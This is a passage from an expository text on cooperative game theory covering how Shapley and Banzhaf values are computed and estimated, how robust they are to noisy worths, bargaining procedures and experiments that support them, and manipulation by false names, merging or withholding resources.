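Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, replace this score with the best possible detector for a known type of fault, which compares how likely the readings are with and without the fault. The tests again give the same result for independent sensors. For two correlated sensors where only sensor 1 can be faulty, they conclude that the Shapley test is better when the correlation is close to 1 and worse when it is close to −1. With a standard deviation of 2 and a fault that adds 3 to the reading, they report an error rate of 23 per cent for the simple test, compared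 with 3 per cent for the Shapley test at a correlation of 0.8 and 31 per cent at −0.8.

The claim about negative correlations cannot be right. Reversing the sign of every reading from sensor 2 turns a correlation of −0.8 into one of 0.8 and loses no information, so the error rate must be the same in both cases. The proof wrongly assumes that a coefficient is positive, when it has the same sign as the correlation. The reported error rate of 3 per cent is also too low, since the best test that uses both readings is wrong 10.6 per cent of the time.

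The paper's own formula for the Shapley value gives an error rate of about 12 per cent for both correlations. It also implies that the Shapley test has a lower error rate than the simple one at every correlation other than zero. This is because the Shapley value averages sensor 1's score alone with the amount sensor 1 adds to sensor 2's score, and that amount reflects how the two readings normally move together. For an engineer who is sure that sensor 2 is sound, the joint score is slightly more accurate than the Shapley value. An engineer who is not sure faces the problem in the 2025 paper, where a fault in one sensor makes the other look faulty.

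## Estimating the shares when there are too many members to calculate exactly

Twenty members can form about a million groups, and thirty can form about a billion. If finding each group's worth requires a one-second simulation, finding them all takes 12 days for twenty members and 34 years for thirty. Some games have a structure that makes most of this work unnecessary, as the zones did for the sensors. In other games, the practical method is to find the worths of a sample of groups and estimate the shares from those.

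### Why weighted votes are hard

A threshold and one weight per member completely describe a weighted vote, but its power indices can be very hard to calculate. Kislaya Prasad and Jerry Kelly showed in 1990 that counting a member's swings is #P-complete. Deng and Papadimitriou showed the same in 1994 for the count used to calculate the Shapley–Shubik index.

A member with a single vote changes the outcome only for groups exactly one vote short of the threshold, so counting its swings means counting the groups with exactly that total. Deciding whether any such group exists is NP-complete. Even an approximation within a factor of two is hard, because it would have to tell zero from a tiny positive number. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) cites a proof that no fast method can approximate the Shapley–Shubik index within any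 constant factor unless P equals NP.

Comparing a member's index in two weighted votes is no easier than calculating it. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) prove in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* that the comparison is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their example is an airline that could join one of several alliances and wants to know where it would have the most influence.

### Exact methods that avoid listing the groups

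Exact calculation is hard only when the vote counts are very large. With moderate counts, a program can record how many groups have each vote total, without tracking who is in them. For example, the five shareholders have 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the threshold is 4. To find the swings of one small shareholder, the program adds the other four one at a time, updating the number of groups with each total.

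| Shareholders added so far | 0 votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

When a shareholder with w votes is added, the new entry for each total is the old entry for that total plus the old entry for w votes fewer. The small shareholder is decisive when it joins a group with exactly 3 votes, and there are two such groups, as before. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the program also has to record the size of each group.

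With n members and a threshold of q, the best earlier methods took about nq steps to find every member's Banzhaf index and n²q steps to find every member's Shapley–Shubik index. Kakimura and Terai reduce these to about n + q log q and nq log q. They treat the last row of such a table as the coefficients of a polynomial, here (1 + x³)(1 + x)³, and multiply polynomials with the fast Fourier transform. For 1,000 shareholders and a threshold of 50,000 votes, the Banzhaf calculation falls from 50 million steps to under a million, ignoring constant factors.

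If the votes are populations in the millions, the table becomes too long. Bettina Klinz and Gerhard Woeginger's method takes about n² × 2^(n/2) steps for n members, however large the votes are, or roughly 30 million steps for thirty members. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) gives a method that is fast when there are only a few different weights, because members with equal weights are interchangeable. If thirty shareholders have three different holdings, with ten shareholders each, a group can be described by how many shareholders it has with each holding. Each of these three numbers is between 0 and 10, so there are only 1,331 kinds of group.

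Shares are also easy to calculate exactly in games that break into small parts. The three firms' game was a sum of parts, and the Shapley value split the coefficient of each part equally among its s members. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists the corresponding fractions for other indices. The raw Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2ˢ⁻¹ of the coefficient, so firm 1 gets 96/2 + 84/2 − 132/4 = 57, as before. A game with thirty members and no part larger than three has at most 4,525 coefficients.

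### Sampling orders for the Shapley value

When no such shortcut exists, the simplest way to estimate the Shapley value is to sample orders of joining.

1. Draw an order of all the members at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Let the members join in that order and record how much each one adds.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Average the amounts that each member added.

The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, because the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Like the exact values, the estimated shares add up to the total. Irwin Mann and Shapley used this kind of sampling in 1960 to evaluate the American electoral college.

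Estimates from a small sample can still be far from the true values. If the sampled orders of the three firms are 2, 1, 3 and 3, 2, 1, the estimated shares are 72, 36 and 12, while the true values are 46, 40 and 34. Some programs save time by stopping partway through an order once the remaining contributions look negligible. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that this biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the cut-off.

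### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that needs only the range of the contributions. If they all lie in an interval of width r, the average of m independent draws misses the true value by ε or more with a probability of at most

2 × exp(−2mε²/r²)

Suppose that contributions lie between 0 and 1, and that one member wants an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives

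m = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,450 orders

Dividing the 0.05 by n makes the guarantee cover all n members at once. This raises the number of orders needed to about 35,450 for thirty members and 53,000 for a thousand. Each order uses one worth per member, so thirty members need about 1.06 million worths, instead of a billion for the exact answer. Twenty members need about 670,000, not far below the million that give the exact answer.

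The bound allows for the worst case, so some estimates need fewer orders. If a voter is decisive in 1 per cent of orders, about 380 sampled orders are enough to estimate its index with an error of 0.01, because its contribution is almost always 0. But that error is as large as the index itself, which makes the estimate useless. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 38,000 orders.

Estimating shares from random orders gets harder as the number of members grows. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study owners who pool their data to train a model. An owner who joins k others changes the mix of data by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k. Averaging this over all pool sizes gives a share proportional to log n / n for n owners, so the estimation error has to shrink faster than that. By the paper's worst-case calculation,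 the number of random orders must grow faster than n²/(log n)², which is about 470 for 100 owners and 21,000 for 1,000. Random orders did better than this in the paper's simulations with up to 3,500 artificial owners, because contributions to large pools varied little.

The reasoning should carry over to other pools in which each new member shifts an average. It does not cover votes, because Tamine and colleagues assume the worth changes smoothly as data are added, while in a vote a coalition goes from losing to winning at the threshold. They also assume that the owners are independent draws from one population and that the worths are exact.

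### Reusing every group for the Banzhaf value

To estimate the Banzhaf value, we can sample random groups instead of random orders, tossing a coin for each member to decide whether to include it. A member's estimate is the average worth of the sampled groups that contain it minus the average worth of those that don't. If the sample contained each of the three firms' eight possible groups once, including the empty one, the groups with firm 1 would average 75 and the others 18. The difference, 57, is firm 1's raw Banzhaf value.

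Each worth is used in every member's estimate. Wang and Jia (2022) prove in *Data Banzhaf* that this reduces the number of worths needed for a given guarantee by a factor of n, compared with sampling separately for each member. The worths can be reused because an independent coin toss decides whether each member joins a group, so the other members of groups that include firm 1 are drawn in the same way as the members of groups that exclude it.

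The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, both among groups that include a given member and among groups that don't. No single way of drawing groups at random matches both sets of weights, because the chance of drawing a group of size s from n members would have to be proportional to 1/s for groups with the member and to 1/(n − s) for groups without. The Shapley value therefore can't be estimated by subtracting the average result of the drawn groups without the member from the average result of those with the member. Wang and Jia prove that, among indices that average marginal contributions, this simple difference works only for the Banzhaf index.

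Reuse also has a drawback. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) point out in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that its error depends on the size of the worths, which are usually much larger than the contributions.

### Getting more from each worth

One way to reduce the error is to find the shares that best predict the sampled worths, where a group's predicted worth is the sum of its members' shares. Abraham Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that if the fit includes every group, weights each size suitably and makes the shares add up to the total, the best-fitting shares are the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, a widely used program for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, fits the shares to a sample of groups, and a version called Leverage SHAP chooses the sample better. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) applies the same approach to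 the raw Banzhaf value and reports smaller errors than plain sampling or reuse.

Witter and colleagues fit a function, such as a set of decision trees, whose shares a computer can calculate exactly. They use sampling only to estimate the shares of what the function leaves unexplained, which is little if the fit is good. Because the Shapley value is additive, adding the two gives an estimate of each member's share.

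The table compares errors when the members are the inputs to a prediction. The 2025 figures are relative squared errors averaged over eight datasets, with 40 worths per member. The 2026 figures, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026), are mean squared errors for a game with 101 members and about 110 worths per member. The two columns use different scales.

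| Method | 2025 comparison | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.00148 | 2.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | – |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 0.75 |
| Fitted trees plus sampling | 0.00014 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | – | 0.13 |

The gains were larger for the raw Banzhaf value. On the 2025 scale, two earlier general-purpose methods had errors of about 0.05, a miss of 23 per cent of the values' overall size. Fitted trees reduced the error to 0.00006, a miss of less than 1 per cent.

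These comparisons are biased towards tree-based methods, because many of the predictions came from tree models. But in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests on a language model with 14 inputs, fitted trees still had one-twentieth of the error of random orders. *PolySHAP* (2026) also found that Kernel SHAP beat random orders in all 14 of its games, by margins from 10 per cent to a factor of 31.

OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, pairs each sampled group with its complement, the group of everyone else. They prove that the Shapley value depends only on the differences in worth between each group and its complement. If each of the three firms could earn 10 alone and each pair earned 10 more than before, with the total for all three unchanged, each firm would gain as much as the other two together, so the Shapley values would still be 46, 40 and 34.

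Pairing each random order with its reverse applies the same idea. In a game with only pair terms, averaging over one order and its reverse gives the exact shares, because each member joins after every other member exactly once across the two orders. When the three sensors at 0°, 60° and 90° join in that order, they add 0, 0.75 and 1.25. In the reverse order, the same sensors add 1.75, 0.25 and 0. The averages, 0.875, 0.5 and 0.625, are the Shapley values.

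For the three firms, pairing each order with its reverse makes the estimate worse. A firm adds little when it joins first or last, so if one order gives a low figure, its reverse does too. The standard deviation of firm 1's estimate is 31 with one order and its reverse, but 26 with two independent orders. Fumagalli and colleagues also warn that pairing does not always help.

The best method also depends on which calculations take the most computing time. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), reversed orders gave a smaller spread per sample in an example with ten members, but Kernel SHAP did better when both methods calculated the same number of worths. In *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026), a program could quickly find what every data point added to a group, while Kernel SHAP used only the group's worth. Given equal time, Kernel SHAP was far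 worse than random orders at finding corrupted data points.

### When the worths are noisy

Sampling more groups does not help much if the measured worth of each group is unreliable. If the measurement errors average out to zero, the calculated Shapley value is correct on average, because the Shapley value is additive. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) derives formulas for the mean and variance of the Shapley value. But a single set of measurements can still put the members in the wrong order.

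Wang and Jia claim that Banzhaf rankings withstand noise best. In their study, the members are the examples that a neural network learns from, and a group's worth is the network's accuracy after training on that group. Training involves chance, so the same group's worth differs each time. Wang and Jia repeated the calculation five times for 20 images. The average agreement between rankings was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value and 0.038 for the Shapley value, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

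Their theorem concerns the smallest change to the worths that could reverse the ranking of two members, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. It assumes that, at every group size, one member adds at least τ more than the other on average. With n members, this change is τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, the largest for any index of this kind. With 20 members, it is 512τ, compared with 13τ for the Shapley value. Errors in a few worths can change the Shapley value substantially because it gives the empty group and the group of all the others a weight of 1/20 each, whereas the Banzhaf value gives every group a weight of 1/524,288.

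The theorem uses only the worths, so it applies to both a market study and an energy pool. But the advantage depends on having many members. With three members the two margins are identical, and with four they are 2τ and 1.9τ. The theorem also covers only rankings, not the division of a fixed total.

The assumption about groups of every size also matters, because it fails when members duplicate each other. Suppose fifteen of twenty sensors cover the same zone, worth 12, and the other five cover nothing. An engineer measures each group's value once, with independent errors of standard deviation 1.

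| | Gap between a useful and a useless sensor | Standard deviation of the error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 0.0007 | 0.0028 |

Estimates of the Shapley value would almost certainly rank a useful sensor above a useless one, but estimates of the Banzhaf value would do so only about 60 per cent of the time. If instead two sensors each had a zone to themselves, and one zone was worth 0.1 more, the sensors' values would differ by 0.1 under both measures. That difference would be easy to detect from the Banzhaf estimates, but the Shapley estimates would often fail to show it.

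When Wang and Jia looked for wrongly labelled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value in eight, did worse in four, and tied in one.

Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, test a different kind of robustness. Their classifier labels a new point by a vote among the five nearest examples, and a group of examples is worth 1 if the vote gives the right label. They keep the worths exact but add useless examples, which have random labels and lie far from the points to be classified. The useless examples all had Banzhaf values of zero, and the Banzhaf values of the original examples did not change. Under the Shapley value, the original examples lost over 25 per cent of their total. A distant example can be among the five nearest only if the group contains very few others,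 and the Shapley value gives such small groups much more weight than the Banzhaf value does.

This matters wherever people could gain by registering members who contribute almost nothing. The Banzhaf value is not better at every task. A Shapley value based on a graded score instead of a right-or-wrong one was much better at finding examples with deliberately wrong labels. However, correcting the examples with the lowest Banzhaf values improved the classifier more, because those examples were changing its decisions.

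### Signs of an unreliable estimate

The simplest way to check an estimate is to run it twice with different random draws. In *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, two runs with random orders differed on 179 of the 800 top-ranked data points. When sampling ran for as long as the exact method, the agreement between the sampled and exact rankings fell from 0.79 with 3,000 points to 0.56 with 30,000, where 1 means the same order. An unstable ranking can still be good enough for some purposes, since random orders found corrupted points almost as well as the exact values did. Two runs can also agree and both be wrong, because an estimator that stops its orders early has the same bias in every run.

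An error bar wider than the gap between two members is another warning. After 100 random orders, firm 1's estimate has a 95 per cent error bar of about ±7, but its true lead over firm 2 is only 6. The error in the lead is larger, about ±13, because firm 1 tends to add a lot in the orders where firm 2 adds little. The firms would need around 440 orders to reduce it to ±6. Anyone who ranks members should therefore calculate the error of each difference directly from the sampled orders. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) describes a method that fits shares to sampled groups and never draws the same group twice. It calculates error bars by resampling, and these should shrink to zero once the sample includes every group.

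Shares estimated from random orders add up to the total even after a single draw, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual shares are accurate. With the coin-toss method, adding an imaginary member who contributes nothing helps show how large the errors are, because that member's true value is 0. Any real member with a similar estimate may also be contributing nothing.

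## Getting members to accept the division

Under the Shapley value, firms 1 and 2 together receive 86, but they could earn 96 without firm 3. Any other division of the 120 would also leave some pair able to earn more on its own. The firms therefore need a reason beyond the worths to accept a division. A contract can make leaving expensive. The firms can also agree on a procedure and accept its result, or they can share a view of what is fair.

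### Offers that everyone must accept

In 1953, John Nash suggested supporting a cooperative solution by designing a game of ordinary moves in which self-interested players end up at that solution. Economists call this line of work the Nash program. An early result for the Shapley value was Gul (1989), in *Bargaining Foundations of Shapley Value*, a model in which the payoffs of efficient equilibria approach the Shapley value as the time between rounds of bargaining shrinks. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Bargaining and Value* (1996), proposed a simpler procedure:

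1. Chance picks one member to propose a division.
2. The others accept or refuse in turn. If all accept, the division takes effect.
3. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves, with some fixed probability, and takes only what it could earn alone. Bargaining starts again among the members who remain, with a new random proposer.

In the version where a rejected proposer always leaves, firms 2 and 3 have 72 to bargain over if they refuse firm 1's offer. Whichever of them then proposes can keep all of it, since the other would get nothing alone, so each expects 36. Firm 1 must therefore offer them 36 each, and it keeps 48.

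| Proposer | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Firm 2 | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| Firm 3 | 48 | 48 | 24 |
| Average | 46 | 40 | 34 |

Each member's payoff, averaged over all proposers, is its Shapley value. A proposer keeps what it adds to the group of all the others, and each other member gets its Shapley value in the game without the proposer. Averaging over proposers gives the same result as averaging over all orders of joining, because each proposer corresponds to the orders in which that member joins last.

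The procedure does not depend on the core because it limits which firms can leave together. Firms 1 and 2 can use their joint 96 only when firm 3 proposes, because a firm drops out if its offer is refused. The pair still has an objection of 12 when firm 1 proposes and 18 when firm 2 does, both larger than the 10 under the Shapley value. The firms therefore need a contract that binds them to the result, or firms 1 and 2 can leave together afterwards.

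The random choice of proposer affects the division less if a rejected proposer usually stays. Suppose the chance of having to leave is one in ten. If firm 2 refuses firm 1's offer, it can expect 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 36 = 39.6, so firm 1 has to offer that much. When firm 1 proposes, firms 1, 2 and 3 get 46.2, 39.6 and 34.2.

### Bidding for the right to propose

Perez-Castrillo and Wettstein, in *Bidding for the Surplus*, published in 2001, removed the luck altogether by adding an auction before the offer. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure*, set out the steps:

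1. Each member names a payment, its bid, to each of the others. A negative bid asks for money.
2. A member's net bid is the sum of the bids it makes minus the sum of the bids it receives. The member with the highest net bid becomes the proposer and pays its bids. Chance breaks ties.
3. The proposer offers each of the others a further payment. If all accept, the proposer pays them and keeps the rest of the total.
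4. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with what it could earn alone, minus the bids it has paid. The others keep those bids and start again without the proposer.

In equilibrium, each member's bid to another equals the other's Shapley value in the full game minus the other's Shapley value in the game without the bidder. Firm 1 bids 40 − 36 = 4 to firm 2 and 34 − 36 = −2 to firm 3. Firm 2 bids 4 to firm 1 and −8 to firm 3, and firm 3 bids −2 to firm 1 and −8 to firm 2. Any two firms make each other the same bid, so every net bid is zero and the proposer is chosen at random. If firm 1 is the proposer, firm 2 gets 4 + 36 = 40, firm 3 gets −2 + 36 = 34, and firm 1 keeps 46. The division is the same if firm 2 or firm 3 is the proposer.

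Firm 3 bids negative amounts because proposing can be a disadvantage. Without bids, it would get 24 by proposing but 36 or 42 when another firm proposed, so it wants the others to pay it to propose. In a convex game, proposing is never a disadvantage.

Both procedures assume that everyone knows the worth of every group and expects the others to reason correctly to the last round, and that no one can make side deals. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure also requires that adding members never lowers a group's worth. The bidding procedure requires that each new member raises a group's worth by at least what that member could earn alone.

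The four companies in the market study fail the second condition. Company 1 could earn 32 alone and adds only 12 to the other three, so as the proposer it would rather have its offer refused. The journal version, *Bidding for the surplus*, has a modified procedure for such games, in which members can end up in separate groups. The outcome is the Shapley value of a new game, where each group's value is the most it could earn, whether it stays together or splits up. For the four companies, the total is then 120 and the shares are 33.42, 29.42, 34.92 and 22.25. Companies 2, 3 and 4 receive 86.58 together but could earn 88, so the outcome is outside the core of the new game, even though that core is not empty.

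### Paying members as they join

The average over orders of joining can be read as a payment plan in which members join one at a time and each receives what it adds on arrival. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, asks whether members would accept this plan. In Lim's model, a randomly chosen outsider can take the next place or let someone else go first.

The final division would be fair on average, but the venture would never start because none of the three firms would want to join first. Firm 1 would earn nothing if it joined first. If it waited and the others didn't, it would be equally likely to join second, which pays 90 on average, or last, which pays 48, so it would expect 69. Firms 2 and 3 would expect 60 and 51 from waiting.

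Lim proves that in convex games, where members add more the later they join, somebody always has a reason to wait, unless each member adds the same amount to every group. The Shapley value lies in the core of these games, so a stable division can come with payments that nobody wants to be first to accept. The overlapping sensors have an empty core, but a sensor's owner would never wait, because a sensor adds most when it comes first.

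Lim's remedy is to adjust everyone's payments each time somebody joins, so that a member's total does not depend on when it joined. When firms 1 and 2 have joined, each holds 48. Firm 3 then adds 24 but receives 34, with firm 1 paying 2 and firm 2 paying 8 to make up the difference. The firms end with 46, 40 and 34, as they would in any other order. Lim proves that payments like these can produce any division of the full total.

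The remedy assumes everyone has already promised to join eventually. Without that promise, firms 1 and 2 would rather keep 48 each than admit firm 3 and receive less.

Lim also studies a cruder plan, in which existing members split equally whatever part of the gain the newcomer does not receive. Of the plans of this kind that give nobody a reason to wait, Lim picks the one closest to paying newcomers their full contributions. In the example of the building owner and the two competing camera companies, the Shapley value gives the owner 2/3 and each company 1/6, while Lim's plan gives the owner 7/12 and each company 5/24. This is three-quarters of the Shapley value plus a quarter of an equal split. If no payment may be negative, the weight on the Shapley value falls to 13/23.

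This mixture can create an objection where none existed. Suppose members 1 and 2 produce 1 together and member 3 adds nothing to any group. The Shapley value gives member 3 nothing, and this division is stable. Lim's plan gives member 3 a share of 1/12 for its place in the order, which leaves members 1 and 2 with 11/12 between them, less than the 1 they can produce on their own.

### What outsiders think is fair

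Laboratory subjects arrive at a similar mixture without any theory. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020), subjects saw what each pair of three recipients could earn and what all three could earn, and then divided the total among them. The division did not affect the subjects' own pay. The experiment had seven games and three versions, with six sessions each. In one version the amounts each group could earn came from the recipients' answers to a quiz, in another from random assignment, and in the third from a story about three musicians who can perform as a duo or a trio.

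Nearly everyone divided the money equally when the recipients were interchangeable. When they weren't, many of the same people gave more to recipients who contributed more, though the differences were smaller than under the Shapley value. In the quiz version, the average division was about 37 per cent Shapley value and 63 per cent equal split. Such a mixture described 93 per cent of subjects better than the nucleolus or a constrained form of equal division. Random assignment gave very similar results, and the musicians' story raised the weight on the Shapley value by about half.

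The subjects clearly rejected Shapley's axiom that a member who adds nothing receives nothing. In one game, recipients 1 and 2 could earn $60 together and recipient 3 added nothing, but recipient 3 still received money on average. A mixture that puts 37 per cent of the weight on the Shapley value and the rest on an equal split gives recipient 3 $12.60.

For the three firms, the same weight gives a division of about 42.2, 40 and 37.8. Firms 1 and 2 would have an objection of 13.8, compared with 10 under the Shapley value. If the firms' owners feel as the subjects did, the division they find fairer will also give the strongest pair more reason to leave.

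No recipient in the seven games could earn anything alone, but later online experiments varied what members could earn alone. Participants gave these amounts much more weight than the Shapley value does, and their divisions were not additive. The mixture may therefore be a good summary only for games in which members can earn nothing alone.

### Procedures in the laboratory

Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering ran a bargaining experiment that they presented at a conference in 1952 and published in 1954. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they hid the players' identities in some games, allowed only a few kinds of bids and replies, and paid players in proportion to their results. They found mixed support for the theories. In symmetric games, players often agreed on equal shares. The four researchers advised later experimenters to use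 asymmetric games, which have no obviously fair division, and to avoid keeping the same players together, because a fixed group treats a series of games as one long game. Where players could talk freely, their personalities and even their places around the table affected the result.

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022) followed both pieces of advice in *An experiment on the Nash program*. They put 176 students in Osaka into groups of four, and each student played four games twice, with new partners each time. Eighty students used Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, in which a rejected proposer always left. The other 96 used a procedure by Eyal Winter, in which members take turns announcing how much they want for joining, and a group forms once it can meet its members' demands. In theory, both procedures always lead to full cooperation and, on average, to the Shapley value.

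Groups cooperated fully in 61.9 per cent of cases with offers and 40.1 per cent with demands. Among the groups that cooperated, demands led to divisions closer to the Shapley value. Relative to the total, the difference was largest in a game worth 100 in which player 1 added nothing to any group.

| Average share | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 40.8 |
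| Offers | 13.0 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 33.1 |
| Demands | 0 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 38.8 |
| Equal division | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The shares under the offer procedure are almost exactly halfway between the Shapley value and an equal split. Player 1's zero share under the demand procedure is less informative, because in this game the researchers counted a group of the other three players as full cooperation, and player 1 never joined them.

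The divisions were closer to equal shares than to the predicted ones in three of the four games when players made offers, and in two when they made demands. Equal division had an advantage in those two games because the Shapley values were fairly equal, ranging from 22 to 30 out of 100 in one of them.

The bidding procedure did worse in an experiment than its theory suggests. Groups using Hart and Mas-Colell's random proposer earned a larger part of the available total than groups that bid for the right to propose, and those that cooperated fully ended up closer to the Shapley value. Winning bidders tended to ask for more for themselves, and the others refused more often. Chessa and colleagues suggest that people who win an auction feel entitled to a larger share, or that the auction selects those who most want to exploit the position.

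Bargaining with fewer rules may work even better. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental Nash program*, let players revise their offers or demands freely. More groups cooperated fully than under the formal procedures, and it hardly mattered whether players made offers or demands. When players could also chat, they divided the total equally more often.

None of these experiments tests the case of the three firms. Every game in de Clippel and Rozen's experiment has a non-empty core, and so does every game in the Osaka experiments with the formal procedures, where groups often failed to agree even though a stable division existed. Votes come closer, because a vote without a veto member always has an empty core. Chessa and colleagues cite an experiment on weighted majority votes by Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Massimo Morelli that also compared offers with demands. The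 first mover gained an advantage under both procedures, but the procedures differed much less than theory predicts. An empty core probably makes full agreement harder, since some pair can always gain by refusing, but these experiments do not measure by how much.

### Registering twice

Members who accept a rule may still try to change the game it applies to. Suppose two sources each supply the same item, worth 12. Each gets 6 under the Shapley value. If the first source registers again under another name, there appear to be three identical members, who get 4 each, so the first source collects 8.

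| Registrations by the first source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its total Shapley value | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Its total raw Banzhaf value | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| The other source's raw Banzhaf value | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Its total after rescaling to 12 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.6 |

Raw Banzhaf values remove the gain from extra registrations, because two members' values add up to the value they would have as a single member. Rescaling the values to sum to 12 restores the whole gain. Raw values still do not protect the honest source, whose payment halves with each extra registration.

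Any rule that treats identical registrations equally faces the same trade-off. Registering twice is pointless only if each payment at least halves whenever another identical member appears. If a single source gets 12, two can then get at most 6 each, three at most 3 each, and four at most 1.5 each. These limits equal the raw Banzhaf values. With three registrations, the rule therefore pays out at most 9 of the 12, even if all three sources are honest. With ten, it pays out at most about 0.23.

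It is usually better to check who the members are. If the organiser can verify ownership, it can count all of one owner's registrations as a single member before calculating anything. Makoto Yokoo, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues showed in 2005 that established rules, including the Shapley value, are vulnerable to false names and collusion where people join anonymously, as on the internet. They proposed assigning worths to sets of skills that members bring instead of to sets of members.

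### Merging

Two members can also gain by registering as one member, as firms 2 and 3 would. But if two of the three identical sources merge, their combined Shapley value falls from 8 to 6.

Whether two members gain by merging depends on the parts of the game. When they belong to the same three-member part, merging reduces their combined share of its coefficient from 2/3 to 1/2. They lose if the coefficient is positive, as with the three sources, and gain if it is negative, as with the firms' −132, where they save a sixth of 132, or 22. Merging does not change the shares of two-member parts, so nobody gains or loses by it in the pairwise sensor games.

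The direction is the same in larger parts, so when the coefficients are positive, two members who share those parts lose by merging, and a member can gain by splitting in two. If a product worth 12 needs components from three suppliers, each gets 4. If one supplier splits its component in two and registers a separate company for each piece, the two companies get 3 each, or 6 in total.

One defence is to treat each verified asset, such as a sensor or a power plant, as a member and pay each owner the sum of its assets' shares. Selling an asset or merging two companies then changes nobody's total. The organiser still has to decide what counts as one asset, because otherwise the supplier with two components would gain in the same way.

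### Withholding resources

A member might also hide part of what it has, hoping that scarcity will make the rest more valuable. Under the Shapley value, a member cannot gain by doing this alone. Hiding a resource only affects groups that contain the member and cannot raise their worth, so the member's marginal contributions and share fall or stay the same. The same is true of the raw Banzhaf value. Countries therefore have a reason to register all their patients in a kidney exchange that sets its targets with the Shapley value.

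The nucleolus offers no such protection when there are four or more members. In Arin's four-member game, member 2's share fell from 6 to 0 when the amount that members 2, 3 and 4 could earn as a group rose. If that increase depends on equipment that belongs to member 2, member 2 does better by hiding it.

Even with the Shapley value, a firm can gain by hiding an asset if the firms use the value only as a fallback. Suppose they agree to choose a stable division if there is one and the Shapley value otherwise. With the true worths the core is empty, and firm 1 gets 46. Now firm 1 hides an asset that matters only when it works with firm 2 alone, which lowers that pair's worth from 96 to 84 and leaves the total at 120. The pairs' worths then add up to exactly 240, twice the total, so the only stable division is 48, 36 and 36, and firm 1 gains 2. If the firms had agreed to always use the Shapley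 value, hiding the asset would have cut firm 1's share to 44.
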